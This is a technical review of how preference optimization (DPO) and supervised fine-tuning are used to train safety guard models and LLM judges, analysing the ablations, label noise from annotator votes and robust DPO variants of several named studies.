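It is less obvious why DPO on reasoning should improve answers without reasoning. The loss includes the probabilities of the two long rollouts but not that of the short answer, so any benefit has to come through shared parameters. The same layers process the input before the guard writes either kind of answer. If a pair makes the guard more likely to write that the film script is a pretext, training may strengthen the network's internal representation of pretexts, which the short answer can also use. But training could instead change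 only how the guard continues an argument it has already begun, and then the short answers would hardly improve.

*DT-Guard* provides direct evidence that some of the benefit transfers, because the Ant Group team tested every stage with reasoning turned off. The rise from 86.4 to 87.8 was therefore an improvement in the short answers. Its SFT experiments are less encouraging:

| Reasoning in the SFT data | Average F1, labels only |
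|---|---|
| None | 85.6 |
| Every example | 82.8 |
| Half of the examples | 84.0 |
| All borderline examples and half of the rest | 86.0 |

Training on reasoning alone made the short answers worse, which the team attributes to the mismatch between the training and deployed formats. The best mixture was only 0.4 points better than training without reasoning.

Sreedhar and colleagues had more success with a half-and-half mixture. They marked the start of each training example to show whether the answer should include reasoning. When answering without reasoning at test time, their Llama guard scored 84.7 on safety benchmarks, compared with 83.2 for a guard trained only on labels. For a smaller Gemma model, the scores were 81.6 and 80.7. The two studies differ in data, models and prompts, so it is hard to say why only one mixture helped.

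DT-Guard's developers could test whether the reasoning in its pairs matters by deleting it from both rollouts, keeping the labels and running DPO again. If the gain stayed the same, choosing the right examples would be enough, as Xu and colleagues' results on hateful memes suggest. The current procedure may also skip inputs that the guard misjudges when it writes only labels. If the guard reasons during the rollouts, it might get such an input right three times out of three, and the procedure would then leave it out.

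### Would more SFT on the same examples do as well?

As with the hateful-memes study, neither paper has a run that continues SFT on the hard examples used for DPO, so the gains may not all come from the DPO loss. DT-Guard's extra SFT added 0.4 points and its DPO stage added 1.4, but the two stages used different examples. The SFT examples were the ones the guard always got wrong, so they were probably harder to learn and more often mislabelled. The Ant Group team argues that DPO suits the mixed examples better because the guard can already produce a correct answer and only needs to do so consistently. This is plausible, but SFT on the correct rollouts could also make the guard more consistent.

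The closest work to the missing comparison is by Sreedhar and colleagues, who added extra copies of their difficult examples to the training set and ran a second round of SFT. This raised average F1 by about half a point. GuardReasoner gained between 0.2 and 0.5 points from DPO on the model's own pairs, and up to 1 point with the extra models' pairs. The experiments used different data and benchmarks, so the similar gains do not prove that the methods are equally good, but they make it harder to credit the DPO loss with GuardReasoner's whole gain. Sreedhar and colleagues list the lack of a DPO run on their difficult examples as a limitation of their study.

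Recent work on chat models gives a further reason to try SFT. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided preference pairs by the gap between the quality ratings that language models had given the two answers. DPO worked best on the pairs with large gaps and worst on those with small ones. They then used DPO on the pairs with larger gaps, followed by SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. This gave a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Using the smallest-gap pairs for SFT also gave a higher adjusted win rate than leaving them out.

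The method was sensitive to the rating gap below which a pair went to SFT. When Pang and colleagues doubled that threshold, the adjusted win rate dropped to 6.5%. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, ordinary DPO outperformed the method, 20.4% to 16.6%.

"Difficult" also means something different for GuardReasoner pairs than for chat pairs. When two chat answers have nearly equal ratings, there is little reason to prefer either. In a GuardReasoner pair, one verdict matches the label and the other contradicts it, so the preference is clear even though the guard is undecided. The warning about DPO therefore applies most directly to inputs with doubtful labels, such as those DT-Guard calls borderline, because the chosen and rejected rollouts may both be defensible.

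Liu and colleagues did not return to the question in *GuardReasoner-VL*, their later guard for images and text, which uses online reinforcement learning after SFT. The missing experiment would start from the same reasoning model and compare DPO on the pairs with SFT on only the chosen rollouts, using the same number of steps and a few random seeds for each. It would take little compute, since the DPO stage of the 8B GuardReasoner took just over five GPU-hours, about a fifth of the time its first SFT stage needed.

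## ReasoningShield and GuardTrace-VL: pairs taken from annotators' disagreement

GuardReasoner and DT-Guard rely on existing labels to tell correct rollouts from incorrect ones. In 2025, researchers building guards for reasoning traces had to create those labels first. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, had three large language models judge each trace and took their preference pairs from the traces on which the models disagreed. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, used the same method for models that reason about images as well as text, and added a second round of DPO.

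Reasoning traces are harder to judge than answers because dangerous details can appear in the middle of a trace that ends in a refusal. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a model works out how to bypass the lock on an electrical distribution box, then advises the user to contact a professional. In a pilot study by Li and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 44.7 on answers from the chatbot Grok-3 but only 29.3 on its traces.

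### How votes become pairs

Each annotator model reads the user's question and the trace, writes an analysis and gives one of three verdicts: safe, potentially harmful or harmful. If the question is how to make a bomb, a trace with step-by-step instructions is harmful. A trace that only mentions getting explosive materials ready is potentially harmful. The votes then determine how the example enters training:

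- If all three verdicts agree, an analysis and its verdict become an SFT example.
- If the vote is two to one, a majority analysis becomes the chosen answer and the minority analysis the rejected one.
- If all three verdicts differ, human experts settle the label.

ReasoningShield's training set has 4,358 examples that annotators labelled unanimously, used for SFT, and 2,642 on which they disagreed, used for DPO. The latter include those that experts settled. GuardTrace-VL's training set has 4,625 unanimous examples, 4,950 with a two-to-one split and 287 with a three-way split.

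This method needs no separate step to create rejected answers, because the votes that produce the label also provide a rejected answer with full reasoning. It also gives the developer little choice about which examples to use for DPO, since a unanimous vote provides no wrong analysis to reject.

However, as with Capital One's rejected answers, the mistakes may not be ones the guard would make, because the annotators have 24 to 72 billion parameters and the guards only 1 to 3 billion. The two analyses in a pair also come from different models. When Li and colleagues tested their annotators with the ReasoningShield prompt on traces from open models, Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 of 89.0, Mistral Small 3.1 had 82.8 and Gemma 3 had 73.7. Gemma was therefore probably in the minority most often, so the guard could lower its DPO loss partly by avoiding Gemma's writing style. A developer could reduce this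 risk by selecting pairs so that each annotator's analyses are chosen as often as they are rejected.

### ReasoningShield's ablation

Li and colleagues compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on their smaller guard, based on Llama 3.2 1B. DPO raised F1 from 76.8 to 86.3 on reasoning traces and from 72.5 to 81.3 on ordinary answers. These gains of about nine points are far larger than those for GuardReasoner and DT-Guard, which were about one point.

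How much of this is due to DPO depends on what the SFT-only model trained on. Li and colleagues say the two runs had the same data size. If the SFT-only model also trained on the majority analyses of the 2,642 split examples, the comparison provides the control that the GuardReasoner and DT-Guard studies lack, and it strongly favours DPO. If the SFT-only model trained only on the unanimous examples, its training data had no difficult traces, and the comparison combines the effects of the loss and of 61% more data. The description fits the first possibility better, but the paper doesn't list the SFT-only model's training examples.

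Formatting may also have contributed. The untrained Llama model scored 6.1% accuracy on a task where guessing between safe and unsafe would score about 50%, so most of its answers can't have contained a usable verdict. The ablation results don't include the number of invalid answers that remained after SFT. Li and colleagues repeated the evaluation of the finished 1B guard five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.27 points, but this measures randomness in generating answers, not variation between training runs.

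### GuardTrace-VL's two rounds of DPO

GuardTrace-VL starts from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for images and text. After SFT on the unanimous examples, the first DPO round uses the 4,950 two-to-one pairs. Xiang and colleagues then ran the resulting guard on the inputs from those pairs and looked for conflicts with the recorded labels. For each conflict, a larger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, judged whether the guard or the label was wrong. When it judged the guard wrong, the guard's answer replaced the original rejected analysis. This produced 726 new pairs, which the team combined with the 287 pairs settled by experts for a second DPO round.

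The new pairs fix the mismatch between the annotators' mistakes and the guard's. They also show that after the first round's two passes over the preference data, the guard was still wrong on at least 15% of the inputs it had trained on, as judged by Qwen3-VL-Plus.

| Test set | Items | F1 after SFT | After first DPO round | After second DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Eval-VL | 600 | 89.89 | 92.16 | 93.33 |
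| HADES-Eval | 400 | 94.14 | 94.81 | 95.88 |
| MM-Eval | 500 | 90.02 | 90.87 | 91.31 |
| MMJ-Eval | 500 | 89.53 | 91.12 | 92.39 |
| Average, weighted by items | 2,000 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 93.1 |

Each round raised F1 on all four test sets, including MM-Eval and MMJ-Eval, whose questions come from sources outside the training data. The individual gains are small for sets of this size, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all eight increases.

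It is much less certain that the DPO loss caused the gains. The first DPO round more than doubled the number of examples the guard was trained on, and it added the difficult ones. Only 11% of the SFT examples were potentially harmful, compared with 32% of the DPO examples, so the SFT model had trained on few borderline traces. SFT on the majority analyses of the same 4,950 examples would show how much of the gain came from the data. The ablation doesn't include this run, and the supplement's extra experiments test the finished guard on other benchmarks.

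The test labels may also favour GuardTrace-VL. The three annotator models' votes provided provisional test labels, which human experts then audited. If the experts tended to leave doubtful votes unchanged, a guard trained on the same models' votes would have an advantage. ReasoningShield's test set avoids this problem because three researchers labelled it independently, without model votes. On that set, the 3B guard scored 91.8 on traces from open models, ahead of Qwen2.5-72B's 89.0, and 81.4 on traces from commercial models, slightly behind Qwen's 82.5.

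Qwen3-VL-Plus is also a questionable choice of judge for the second round. On 150 test examples, its labels matched the experts' 96.0% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the majority vote, a difference of one example. As a baseline on all 2,000 test items, it had an accuracy of only 85.3% and an F1 of 87.5, below the guard's score after SFT alone. It is unclear why its two accuracy figures are so far apart. Xiang and colleagues also don't report how often it chose the guard's label over the recorded one, which would have given a rough estimate of the error rate in the preference data.

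### How reliable is a two-to-one label?

Suppose there are two labels, and three annotators make independent errors. If each is right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of examples and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so a unanimous label is right 98.5% of the time. When the vote is two to one, the majority is right on 38.4% of all examples and wrong on 9.6%, so the majority label is right only 80% of the time. This is no better than one annotator's label, because the two opposing votes cancel out and leave one.

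| Accuracy of each annotator | Votes that split | Unanimous labels right | Split labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 92.7% | 70% |
| 80% | 48% | 98.5% | 80% |
| 90% | 27% | 99.9% | 90% |

An accuracy of 80% is close to what Li and colleagues' pilot data imply. Their majority vote matched human labels on 92.3% of those data. Three independent annotators would reach that rate if each were right 83% of the time. On that assumption, about 450 of ReasoningShield's 2,642 preference pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen. The same calculation for GuardTrace-VL gives an accuracy of 87% per annotator and about 640 wrong pairs out of 4,950. Both estimates are rough because neither team reports the accuracy of split labels separately.

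This recipe uses DPO, the loss that exaggerates confidence most, on the least reliable labels. If the responses were bare labels, β were 0.1 and the reference model gave both labels equal probability, an 80% majority for one label would give that label an optimal probability of about 0.999999. The actual data are worse in one respect, because each trace appears in only one pair and the DPO loss includes no information about the split vote.

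The split examples were worth keeping, because they lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a guard most needs training, and a label that is right 80% of the time still carries information. SFT would not avoid the problem of wrong labels, because a wrong label initially changes a good guard more under SFT than under DPO.

### Correlated annotators and a middle level

Language models train on similar text and tend to make some of the same mistakes, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. How this affects split labels depends on which annotators share errors.

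Suppose all three annotators are fooled by the same 10% of traces, perhaps because these present dangerous instructions as safety education. Each annotator must then be right on 89% of the other traces to be right 80% of the time overall. Under these assumptions, unanimous labels are right only 86% of the time, while split labels are right 89% of the time. Because the annotators agree on the traces that fool them all, those errors go into the SFT data undetected.

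If two annotators always agree with each other and the third is independent, a two-to-one vote is one opinion against another, so the majority is right only half the time, while unanimous labels are right 94% of the time. Choosing two annotators from the same model family could bring a dataset closer to this case.

GuardTrace-VL's annotators were not close to that extreme. Xiang and colleagues took 500 two-to-one votes and measured the similarity of each pair of models. The scores were 0.40 for Mistral and Qwen, 0.31 for Gemma and Mistral, and 0.30 for Gemma and Qwen. These scores show that no two models always voted together, but they can't reveal errors that all three share, because the sample excludes unanimous votes.

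With three verdict levels, two mistaken annotators can choose different levels and so not form a majority. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and errors are split evenly between the two wrong levels, a two-to-one label is right 88% of the time, and about 5% of votes split three ways. But errors are rarely split evenly. An annotator who misjudges a safe trace is much more likely to call it potentially harmful than harmful. If all the errors on safe traces go to the middle level, two-to-one labels on those traces are right only 80% of the time, the same as with two levels.

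The middle level also makes some pairs less useful for deciding what to flag. Both teams count "potentially harmful" as unsafe when they calculate F1. A pair that prefers "potentially harmful" to "harmful" therefore trains the model on a distinction that doesn't affect the score, although it matters to an operator who lets the middle level through. In GuardTrace-VL's first DPO round, half of the chosen verdicts were "safe", so at least half of the pairs contrasted safe with unsafe. Calling bomb instructions "safe" is also a worse mistake than calling them "potentially harmful", but DPO initially gives equal weight to the pairs that correct each mistake.

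Borderline traces are still difficult for ReasoningShield's 3B model after training. It gives the correct level for 81.7% of potentially harmful traces, compared with 89.6% of safe ones and 98.9% of harmful ones. Li and colleagues attribute many of the errors on potentially harmful traces to hedging phrases such as "theoretically speaking", which can make a risky trace look safe.

### Conservative and robust DPO

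Two modified losses allow for wrong labels. Both assume that the chosen and rejected answers are swapped with the same probability ε in every pair. If m is the DPO margin, the ordinary loss is ℓ(m) = −log σ(βm), and the loss for a swapped pair is ℓ(−m).

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO in 2023. It averages the loss for the recorded order and the loss for the opposite order:

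```
conservative DPO  =  (1 − ε) · ℓ(m)  +  ε · ℓ(−m)
```

Conservative DPO's loss is lowest at σ(βm) = 1 − ε, so the margin m has a finite target even when the dataset contains no disagreement. With ε at 0.2 and β at 0.1, the target is 13.9. For a guard that gives only a label and starts from an undecided reference model, that margin still means a probability of about 0.999999 for the preferred label. The probability would match the label's 80% reliability only if β were 1, so at a small β the guard's scores can't be used as probabilities.

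If a guard writes an analysis, training could reach its target before the verdict changes. ReasoningShield's answers average about 260 to 360 tokens, so small changes in wording can add up to a margin of 13.9.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that the conservative loss is biased, because its average over noisy labels differs from the ordinary loss on clean ones. Their robust DPO subtracts the opposite order instead of adding it:

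```
robust DPO  =  [ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m)  −  ε · ℓ(−m) ]  /  (1 − 2ε)
```

To see why this works, suppose a pair's true margin is m. The dataset records m with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. When we average the loss over these two cases, the ℓ(−m) terms cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(m) is (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m), the loss on the clean label.

The gradients show how differently the two methods behave. For ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair (leaving out the factor β) is σ(−βm). The formulas that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive for the other two simplify to

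```
conservative DPO:   σ(−βm)  −  ε
robust DPO:         σ(−βm)  +  ε / (1 − 2ε)
```

| βm | Ordinary DPO | Conservative, ε = 0.2 | Robust, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 |

Conservative DPO weakens the update from every pair and reverses it once the margin passes the target. Robust DPO strengthens every update, including those from wrong labels, and relies on correctly labelled pairs to outweigh the wrong ones. That can work if the dataset contains many similar traces. But if a guard can memorise individual traces, nothing cancels the update from a wrong label, and that update's weight never falls below 0.33. Conservative DPO looks safer for these two datasets, which have one pair per trace, particularly when training makes several passes over the data.

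Neither method can identify which labels are wrong. If half of all annotators would call a trace unsafe, both methods leave the guard undecided, and if most would, both train it to favour "unsafe". The methods change how much and how quickly training shifts the guard, and they improve its verdicts mainly by keeping a few wrong labels from distorting how it judges similar traces.

Noise also makes each pair less informative. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on robust DPO's estimation error that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. At ε = 0.2, a developer would need about 2.8 times as many pairs to get the same bound as with clean labels, so ReasoningShield's 2,642 pairs would be equivalent to about 950 clean ones. The proof covers a simplified model whose scores are linear in fixed features, so the ratio is only a guide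 for a full language model.

The robust DPO paper tested the method on film-review data and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, with some preferences deliberately swapped. Ordinary DPO deteriorated at high noise rates, and robust DPO held up better than both ordinary and conservative DPO. These were tests of text generation, and the artificial noise matched the assumption behind robust DPO.

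ReasoningShield and GuardTrace-VL both use the ordinary DPO loss, although a dataset of split votes is a natural place to try either correction. The votes also provide a basis for choosing ε, which most preference datasets lack. A developer could also set ε separately for each kind of example, for example with a low value for the 287 pairs that experts settled and a higher one for the two-to-one votes.

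### Errors that lean one way

Random swaps are a poor model of annotators who consistently err in one direction. For example, in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label features of prompts and compared its labels with the most common answer from six human raters. The labels for whether a prompt asked for explicit steps differed from the raters' answer on 43 of 182 prompts, and in all 43 cases Llama had labelled the prompt as asking for steps.

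Lyu and Rahmani also tested what happens when two labelling methods disagree. In one method, Llama labelled features of the prompt and the two answers, and fixed rules turned these labels into a preference. In the other, Llama judged each answer directly. The two methods preferred opposite answers in 93 of 443 pairs, or 21%, close to the error rate in the arithmetic above. They then trained the same chat model with DPO on each set of labels, using five random seeds.

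| Labels used for DPO | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| From features and rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| From direct judgement | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The choice of labels changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 5.1 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 5.5) but had no detectable effect on toxic prompts. The 93 disagreements moved the model's boundary for harmless prompts, whereas random disagreements should have pushed it about equally in both directions. The experiment concerns a chat model's refusals, and Lyu and Rahmani call it exploratory, partly because they had used their own rules to select the pairs. Neither set of labels is known to be correct.

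A single value of ε can't correct this kind of error. If annotators call 30% of safe traces unsafe but only 5% of unsafe traces safe, the guard will learn to flag too much, and a symmetric correction will not move the boundary back. An alternative is to fit a separate reward model and train the language model to reproduce its scores. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that this performs about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. But a guard's reward model trained on the same three annotators' votes could learn their shared errors.

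Having people check a sample of the votes would address the problem more directly. If experts reviewed 150 two-to-one votes for "safe" and 150 for "unsafe", they could estimate each error rate to within about six percentage points. GuardTrace-VL's experts labelled roughly as many traces to settle the three-way splits. Adding a sample of unanimous votes would also expose mistakes that all three annotators share.

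## SFR-Judge: pairs with and without reasoning

The guards in the last three sections learned from pairs of written analyses. With long answers, DPO can lower its loss without changing any verdict, because the margin adds up the changes in log-probability over the whole answer and the verdict may be one token in 250. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each of 250 reasoning tokens in the chosen answer by 0.02, making each about 2% more likely, and leaves the rejected answer's log-probability unchanged. This adds 5 to the margin, whereas raising the verdict's probability from 10% to 74% would add only 2. With β at 0.1, the changes to the reasoning lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.47, and the change to the verdict alone would lower it only to 0.60.

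Changes in wording can also weaken the training signal. If each reasoning token gained 0.2 instead of 0.02, the margin would reach 50 and the gradient's weight would fall from 0.50 to 0.007 for every token in the pair, including the verdict.

A pair also raises only one line of reasoning, while many lines can lead to the same verdict. Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, write the verdict's probability as a sum over all of them:

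```
P( verdict | x )  =  Σ  P( reasoning | x ) · P( verdict | x, reasoning )
```

If the tokens in a 250-token analysis have a typical probability of 0.8, the whole analysis has a probability below one in 10²⁴. Adding 5 to its log-probability makes it about 150 times as likely, but its probability is still negligible. The guard's verdict on the bomb prompt changes only if training also raises the probability of the many similar analyses that reach "unsafe". This usually happens to some extent because the same network parameters produce all of these analyses, but the loss doesn't measure it.

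### Three kinds of pair

In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Salesforce tried to give the verdict a more direct training signal. They trained SFR-Judge, a family of judges (language models that evaluate other models' answers) with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. SFR-Judge can rate an answer from 1 to 5, choose the better of two answers, or decide whether an answer meets a stated requirement. The last task, which they call classification, is the closest to what a guard does.

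The training data contain three kinds of preference pair:

- **Reasoned pairs.** Llama 3.1 70B wrote 20 evaluations of each input, each with a critique and a verdict. An evaluation whose verdict matched the recorded label became the chosen answer, and one whose verdict contradicted it became the rejected answer.
- **Verdict-only pairs.** The team deleted the critiques from reasoned pairs and changed the prompt to ask for the verdict alone.
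- **Reconstruction pairs.** The judge reads a correct evaluation and has to write the answer it describes. The original answer is chosen, and an attempt by the smaller Llama 3.1 8B is rejected.

Of the 680,000 pairs, 70% included reasoning, 15% were verdict-only and 15% were reconstruction pairs. The verdict-only pairs are the same kind as the bare-label pairs in the earlier classification studies, but here they supplement the pairs with reasoning instead of replacing them. The verdict-only pairs add no new inputs or labels.

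Wang and colleagues started from ordinary chat models, without a separate SFT stage. They added an SFT term on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which helps keep that answer's probability from falling. As printed, the loss divides this term by the combined length of input and answer. For a 500-token input and a 250-token answer, with β at 0.1, DPO would initially push the chosen answer's probability up about 37 times as strongly as the SFT term. The SFT term would become stronger only after the margin passed about 43.

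### What each kind of pair added

The team trained several versions of the 8B judge and averaged each version's scores over seven benchmarks for comparing two answers, two for classification, and four for rating.

| Training of the 8B judge | Comparison accuracy (%) | Classification accuracy (%) | Correlation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
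| SFT and DPO, no verdict-only pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction pairs | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| SFT and DPO, all three kinds | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

Removing the verdict-only pairs from training lowered comparison accuracy by 4.6 points, even though the judges wrote critiques during this test. The reduction in data probably does not explain the drop, because removing the equally numerous reconstruction pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Verdict-only training therefore seems to have improved verdicts that followed reasoning. DT-Guard depends on the opposite transfer, from training pairs with reasoning to answers without it.

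The result fits the dilution argument but doesn't prove it. As in Capital One's pairs, the critique almost determines the verdict. The important tokens are the few where the critique starts to favour one answer, and the rest dilute their signal. A verdict-only pair avoids this because the network has to judge the input before writing anything.

The evidence is weaker for classification. Removing the verdict-only pairs lowered the average score by 1.1 points, but one of the two benchmarks has only 930 questions, so sampling error in that benchmark alone could move the average by about 0.8 points. For ratings, removing these pairs made no difference.

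The ablation had no run without the reasoned pairs, so it can't show whether verdict-only pairs would have been enough. Tests of the finished judges give partial evidence on whether reasoning helps at the time of use. When the 8B judge gave its verdicts without reasoning first, its comparison accuracy fell by about 0.9 points and its classification accuracy by 0.4. The 70B judge's classification accuracy did not fall. Reasoning mattered much more for ratings, where the 8B judge's correlation with the reference scores dropped from 0.68 to 0.58 without it.

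Wang and colleagues also compared two sources of rejected answers at an earlier stage of development. The chosen answers always came from the 70B Llama. Comparison accuracy was 78.8% when the rejected answers came from the same model and 77.6% when they came from the 8B model. Classification accuracy was 85.5% and 84.5%, respectively. Two answers from one model share a style, so DPO has fewer ways to widen the margin through wording. The small gains are consistent with this, though the 70B model's mistakes may also be more instructive.

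### Classification and safety scores

SFR-Judge's best-known results are its averages on the seven comparison benchmarks, where the 8B judge scored 80.9% and the 70B judge 84.3%, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o. Its classification and safety results are more relevant to guards but less impressive.

In classification, the 8B judge scored 85.4%, close to GPT-4o's 85.5%, but the 8B model had already scored 82.4% before training. Training added 2.0 points to the 70B model's score and 5.4 to the 12B model's. The two benchmarks test whether a document supports a claim and whether an answer follows a particular instruction, so neither tests safety.

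The main evidence on safety is one category of RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists leaderboard scores for the untrained Llama models.

| Judge | RewardBench overall (%) | RewardBench safety (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 88.7 | 86.2 |
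| SFR-Judge 12B | 90.3 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 84.0 | 82.8 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 92.7 | 91.6 |

A better prompt may account for much of the 8B judge's 22-point gain. Across the seven comparison benchmarks, a better prompt raised the untrained 8B model's average from 53.2% to 71.2%, and training then raised it to 80.9%. All three SFR-Judges scored lower on safety than on RewardBench as a whole.

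Skywork-Critic, a judge built on the same 8B Llama model as SFR-Judge 8B, scored 91.1% on safety, almost five points higher. Its developers used SFT to train it to give verdicts without explanations. It had different training data and handles only comparisons, so the training method alone may not explain the gap. But the result shows that a judge of this size can do well on this safety test without written reasoning or DPO.

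The 8B SFR-Judge also scored 94.1% on HHH, against 93.2% for GPT-4o. HHH is a set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so only part of it concerns safety.

### Con-J: hints when every sample agrees

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J, a 7-billion-parameter judge for comparing two answers, on pairs of its own evaluations. They sampled eight evaluations per input and paired correct ones with incorrect ones, much as GuardReasoner's developers did later. If all eight agreed, the researchers gave the model a correct hint about which answer was better, then an incorrect one, and paired the two resulting evaluations.

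Hints can therefore produce a pair for an input that the model always gets wrong, which GuardReasoner has to discard. Removing the hints lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on creative writing, 7.6 on maths and 1.9 on code. A developer could use the same method for a guard by telling it first that the bomb prompt was harmful and then that it was harmless, but the method also produces a fluent argument for every wrong label in the dataset.

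| Con-J variant | Writing (%) | Maths (%) | Code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on correct evaluations | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO on pairs | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Conventional reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |

DPO beat SFT by 7 to 21 points, far more than in most of the guard studies. SFT was a weak baseline here because it trained the model to repeat evaluations it could already write. Ye and colleagues add that correct evaluations share phrases such as "has logical errors" whichever answer wins, so SFT can learn the phrases without learning when they apply. The conventional reward model, which outputs only a score for each answer, learned from the same human preferences and came within a point of Con-J on maths and code. Most of the advantage over SFT therefore came from using the labels well, which ordinary supervised training of a scoring model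 also did.

Con-J also helps fill the gap in SFR-Judge's ablation. In an experiment on maths data, a version trained and tested without written reasoning did about as well on ordinary test questions as the version with it. Reasoning helped when the training data had a misleading pattern, such as better answers also being longer, and the test data reversed that pattern. When the pattern appeared in more than about a third of the training data, the version without reasoning did significantly worse. Safety datasets may contain similar shortcuts, such as alarming words that appear mostly in unsafe prompts.

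As Con-J trained on more pairs, GPT-4o rated its reasoning as more correct but less consistent with its verdicts. In one example, Con-J chose the right solution to an arithmetic problem while calling the wrong one accurate. Ye and colleagues suspect that the verdicts improved faster than the reasoning because the labels supervise only the verdict. This complicates the dilution argument, because if they are right, pairs with reasoning can still teach verdicts effectively, though the reasoning may suffer.

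The public version of Con-J scored 88.0% on RewardBench's safety category, against 73.6% for the untrained model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety preferences, training raised the score by only 1.2 points, from 67.2% to 68.4%. A gain on one safety benchmark may therefore be a poor predictor of the gain on another.

### The two-stage judge of February 2025

Yu and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter RISE-Judge with SFT and then DPO. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. If it was right both times, its evaluation became an SFT example. If not, the input went to the DPO stage, where the SFT model wrote six evaluations and the team paired correct ones with incorrect ones.

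RewardBench accuracy was 87.7% after SFT and 92.7% after DPO, with about 20,000 examples in each stage. Running DPO directly on the chat version of the same Qwen model gave 91.8%, so the SFT stage added only about one percentage point. The final judge scored 91.9% on safety, compared with 87.7% for the untrained chat model.

As with DT-Guard, DPO trained on new and harder inputs, and no run applied SFT to the chosen evaluations of those inputs. The examples GPT-4o failed on may also include many with wrong labels, like GuardReasoner's hard examples.

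RISE-Judge matched SFR-Judge 70B's overall RewardBench score with fewer than half the parameters and about 6% as much data. DeepSeek-GRM, another judge from 2025, has 27 billion parameters and scored 86.0% on RewardBench. Voting over 32 samples raised this to 88.5%, and adding a second model to guide the voting raised it to 90.4%. SFR-Judge's lead over GPT-4o is now mostly of historical interest, but newer work hasn't replaced its method of building training data in the same way.

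Developers still use DPO for judges in 2026. *Learning to Prefer Reliably* (2026) describes judges of emotion descriptions trained on labels alone, first with SFT and then with DPO. *FairJudge* (2026) takes chosen evaluations from a stronger teacher and rejected ones from the current judge or a weaker one. This makes it easier for the judge to learn the stylistic shortcut that SFR-Judge's developers reduced. Others also train judges with online reinforcement learning, as in *Think-J* (2025) and *JURIST* (2026).

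### From answer quality to safety

The dilution calculation applies to any guard that writes reasoning, because it depends only on answer length. The argument for taking both answers from the same model should also apply to other preference pairs, such as ReasoningShield's.

The size of the gains is less likely to carry over. Judges that compare two answers often favour one because of its position. The untrained 8B Llama model gave the same verdict in both orders only 72% of the time, compared with 89% for SFR-Judge 8B. Some of the improvement in comparison accuracy may come from correcting this bias, which a guard reading a single prompt doesn't have. A guard also has nothing to compare the prompt with, and *J4R* (2025) notes that judging one answer alone is harder than comparing two, for people and apparently for models.

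Judges provide cleaner evidence than guards in one respect. A guard's F1 can rise just because it flags more prompts, but a judge can't improve on a balanced test by choosing "A" more often, because swapping the two answers reverses the correct verdict.

None of the reasoning guards described earlier was trained on both reasoned pairs and verdict-only pairs. SFR-Judge's training data included BeaverTails, whose question-and-answer safety labels closely match response moderation, but its developers did not test it on that task. Testing the combination on GuardReasoner would require few resources, since the verdict-only pairs could be made by removing the reasoning from some existing pairs and then added to the DPO data. The test would need to measure calibration as well as F1.

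A developer could also start from a general judge instead of a chat model. Wang and colleagues used DPO, with β at 0.01, to train both SFR-Judge 8B and the original Llama model on 12,500 comparisons between answers that were faithful to a source text and answers that weren't. On a related benchmark, the judge reached 55.6% and the Llama model 45.2%. No one has tested whether starting from a judge would also help a model learn a safety policy.

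## How DPO can lower the probability of the correct verdict

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even while the correct verdict becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen with three labels, but not when two labels share all the probability, because then one label gains whatever the other loses.

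Suppose the recorded label for a prompt is "unsafe", and the preference pair contrasts it with "borderline", the guard's most likely wrong answer. The table shows two possible results of training and the loss for each at β = 0.1.

| | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Displaced result | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Intended result | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

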